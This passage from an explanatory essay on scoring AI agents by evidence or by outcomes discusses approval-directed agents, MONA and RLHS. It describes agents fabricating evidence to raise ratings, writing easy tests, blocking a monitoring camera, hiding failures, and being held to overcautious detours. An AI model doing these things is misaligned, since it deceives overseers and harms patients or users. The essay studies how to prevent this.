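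The experiment also included an instruction that roughly stated the evidence-relative standard in plain language. It told the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound on that basis. The rate of wrong choices fell from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. It fell further, to 3.1 percent, with a different instruction that used the same wording after successes and failures and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. Explaining the standard to a judge evidently helps, but it helped less than removing the assumption that every failure has a lesson in it.

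### Recording what the agent expected

A judge can learn something about an agent's evidence by asking the agent, before anyone knows the result, whether it expects to succeed. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this. It describes a "hindsight trap" in which a confident success earns the same score as a lucky guess, and a failure the agent expected earns the same score as one it didn't. The method asks the model to predict success, failure or neither. If the prediction is wrong, the attempt counts twice as much in training by default.

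On a set of science questions, the method reduced the model's confident failures. By the end of training, 23.9 percent of the attempts the model expected to succeed failed, compared with 34.2 percent under the standard method. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0 to 64.0 percent, and a control run labeled "random" reached 65.4. Giving extra weight only to failures reduced confident failures nearly as much, to 25.0 percent, but helped much less on a second task that involved using tools. So there is some evidence that the predictions make the model better at judging when it will fail, but little that they improve its answers.

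Zhang and colleagues also split the uncertainty about an outcome into two parts, which helps decide what a judge should expect of an agent. The parts are the chance that would remain even for somebody with the judge's information and the uncertainty that this information would remove. If Jill prescribes B at even odds, all of her uncertainty is of the second kind, because a judge who knows the cure knows exactly what will happen. Training on her predictions cannot reduce this uncertainty, so the best she can do is report that she doesn't know.

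A prediction shows what the agent believed, which may not be what its evidence supported. A judge who excused every agent that expected to succeed would be using the belief-relative standard, which rewards convenient beliefs. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by making a failure count for more when the agent was confident.

### Agents that aim at approval

A developer could build an agent that predicts how a judge would rate each possible act, rather than score its acts after the fact. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes such an agent, Arthur, and his overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible act if he considered it at length, then takes the act with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't actually have to rate most acts, so the imagined Hugh can have hours to think, many assistants and even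 the benefit of hindsight.

Christiano noticed that an overseer who knows more than the agent causes a problem, and his example has the same structure as Jill's. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best act 1 and every other act 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives.

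Christiano suggests two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh could give the top rating to whatever was best before anyone knew the outcome, which is the evidence-relative standard. Or he could use an amount score, which reflects how good or bad each outcome would be, with a very low rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and a small penalty for needless caution. Christiano adds that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering, but doesn't make it a condition. It seems unnecessary for the second remedy, because if Hugh puts the right value on every outcome, Arthur can weigh those values by how likely he thinks each outcome is.

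The first remedy does depend on it, because Hugh can't tell what was best given Arthur's evidence without knowing that evidence. In Oesterheld's model, the overseer knows everything the agent knows, so this difficulty doesn't arise. In practice, an overseer often has to rely on what the agent reports.

Some critics reject the whole approach, arguing that an agent aiming at high evaluations isn't aiming at good results. If it searches widely for the plan its evaluator would rate highest, it will tend to find plans the evaluator overrates. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, each really worth 4, and the evaluator's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest rating will be about 7.2, for a plan that is really worth only 4. If the agent also has one plan truly worth 6, that plan will get the highest rating only about one time in eight. With ten ordinary plans instead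 of 1,000, it would do so about two-thirds of the time. This example assumes random errors, but an agent that understood its evaluator could also look for mistakes deliberately.

Christiano accepts that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find acts that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. Christiano hopes to prevent this by making the agent seek approval for each step of its thinking as well as for its final choice. Hugh would not approve of a search for his own blind spots, so the agent wouldn't begin one. This works only if Hugh can recognize such a search.

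The critics favor an agent that cares directly about its patients, or whatever else the developer values. A fair reply is that this agent also has to be trained, and if it earns rewards for fooling its judge, it may come to care about the wrong thing. The judge's mistakes therefore do damage under either plan. The critics still have a point about timing, because an agent that aims for high evaluations keeps seeking them after training, when it may be more capable and its overseer less able to keep up.

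### Judges who see only what the agent shows them

Scoring by the evidence gives an agent a new way to raise its score, by misreporting its evidence. Jill could do this if the judge learns about test results only from her and never sees what happens to her patients.

| What Jill does | Rating from her report | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that she has no test result, prescribes A | 4 | 4 |
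| Invents a result that makes B 99 percent likely to be the cure, prescribes B | 8.9 | −45 |

The second rating is correct on the evidence the judge has. Training on these ratings would teach Jill to invent test results and kill half her patients. A judge who saw the patients' outcomes would give B an average rating of −45 whatever Jill reported. So an evidence-relative judge needs a record of the evidence that the agent can't alter, such as a result sent straight from the laboratory. An outcome judge needs a similarly reliable record of the outcomes.

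In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues showed that when human raters see only part of what an agent does, training on their ratings can favor agents that hide their failures or waste effort on making a good impression. The second fault is easy to miss because the agent says nothing false. If Jill's judge gives an extra 2 points for every test that appears in the file, and each test she orders takes 1 point off her score, she will order tests that give her no information. The ratings of the useless X-ray suggest that real judges would reward her for it.

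### Hindsight and foresight

One response is to tell the rater more about the consequences. In RLHS, a method Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025, raters see a simulation of what would happen next before they give a rating. For example, if a shopping assistant assures a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, the customer may be delighted straight after the conversation. A customer who has read a simulated account of taking the television home and looking for the feature will give a lower rating.

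This moves the rating closer to an amount score and brings the risk of outcome bias. A rater who reads about one simulated patient recovering on drug B may praise a reckless prescription. Showing several simulations would help. If Jill's rater saw ten patients whom nobody could have told apart, five cured by B and five killed by it, the rater would see how bad the gamble was, because people find odds easy to judge in this form. The simulations have to reflect the real odds, though. If the simulator treated the false claim about the television as true, the assistant would escape a penalty.

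In the same year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed the opposite with MONA, a method that rewards an agent based on an overseer's foresight and keeps later results out of the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early act credit for rewards that arrive later. Jill could learn to order a blood test this way, even though the benefit comes only when the patient recovers. But an agent can also learn early acts that corrupt the later reward. MONA gives each act credit only for its immediate reward and for the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the act to be.

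In one MONA experiment, a language model writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. Under ordinary training, it can raise its later reward by writing tests that are easy to pass. MONA removes this incentive by not counting success on the tests when training the step that wrote them. In another experiment, set in a simple grid world, an agent can block a camera that monitors it and then collect reward for work its designers didn't want. Ordinary training taught both strategies, and MONA prevented them without having to detect them.

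The drawback is that the agent can't learn from results that its overseer failed to predict. Suppose Jill's overseer wrongly believes that the blood test is right only 90 percent of the time. No test result would then seem to justify prescribing B or C, so the overseer values a plan that includes the test at 3 points and one that goes straight to drug A at 4. Jill learns to skip the test. Because the test is actually always right, skipping it loses 5 points per patient. Treating more patients won't correct the mistake, because the score for the decision to test doesn't depend on whether they recover. Under ordinary training on outcomes, Jill would learn the test's benefit once she had tried it often enough.

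The choice between hindsight and foresight therefore depends partly on which record an agent could tamper with. Nobody can fake a patient's survival for long, so the developer of a medical agent has good reason to score it by results. When the reward comes from a test, camera or report that the agent controls, a good prediction may be more useful than a measurement the agent has corrupted.

### When approval makes an agent too cautious

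An agent that needs approval takes a risky action only if both it and its overseer think the risk is worthwhile. Christiano similarly writes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the lesser of his own ability and Hugh's. Suppose Jill has good evidence that B is 99 percent likely to be the cure. Prescribing it is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. If the overseer can't follow her evidence and puts the chance at 90 percent, the overseer rates B at −1. Jill then prescribes A, and her patients lose an average of 4.9 points each. If she can explain the evidence well enough to raise the overseer's estimate above about 95 percent, she can prescribe B and avoid this loss.

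The wording of a rule can have the same effect. For the bridge, Christiano first suggests that Arthur should get a high rating only if he drives across "and knows that it is safe," and then restates the rule more generally as rewarding the best act as judged before the event, which isn't equivalent. Suppose crossing is worth 1 point, a collapse −1,000 and a detour 0. With a 1 percent chance of collapse, crossing has an expected value of about −9, and Arthur should take the detour. With a chance of one in 10,000, the expected value is about 0.9, and he should cross. But he still doesn't know for certain that the bridge is safe, and since drivers rarely do, an overseer who insisted on certainty would keep him off bridges he should cross.

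Overseers may also have their own reasons to prefer caution. If people blame the overseer for a collapse but never hear about the hours lost to detours, it will gradually rate detours more favorably. An amount score can correct for this only if somebody counts what is lost by holding back. Otherwise the agent may end up like the language model that answered "I don't know" to every medical question.

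Asking the overseer is sometimes better than either acting or holding back. Christiano thinks Hugh should require Arthur to ask in some high-stakes cases, even when Arthur correctly predicts the answer. A question can be scored the same way as a blood test. If Jill's overseer can identify the cure and an interruption costs 2 points, asking is worth 8, so she should ask. If the overseer knows no more than she does, asking is worth 2, because she will prescribe A either way.
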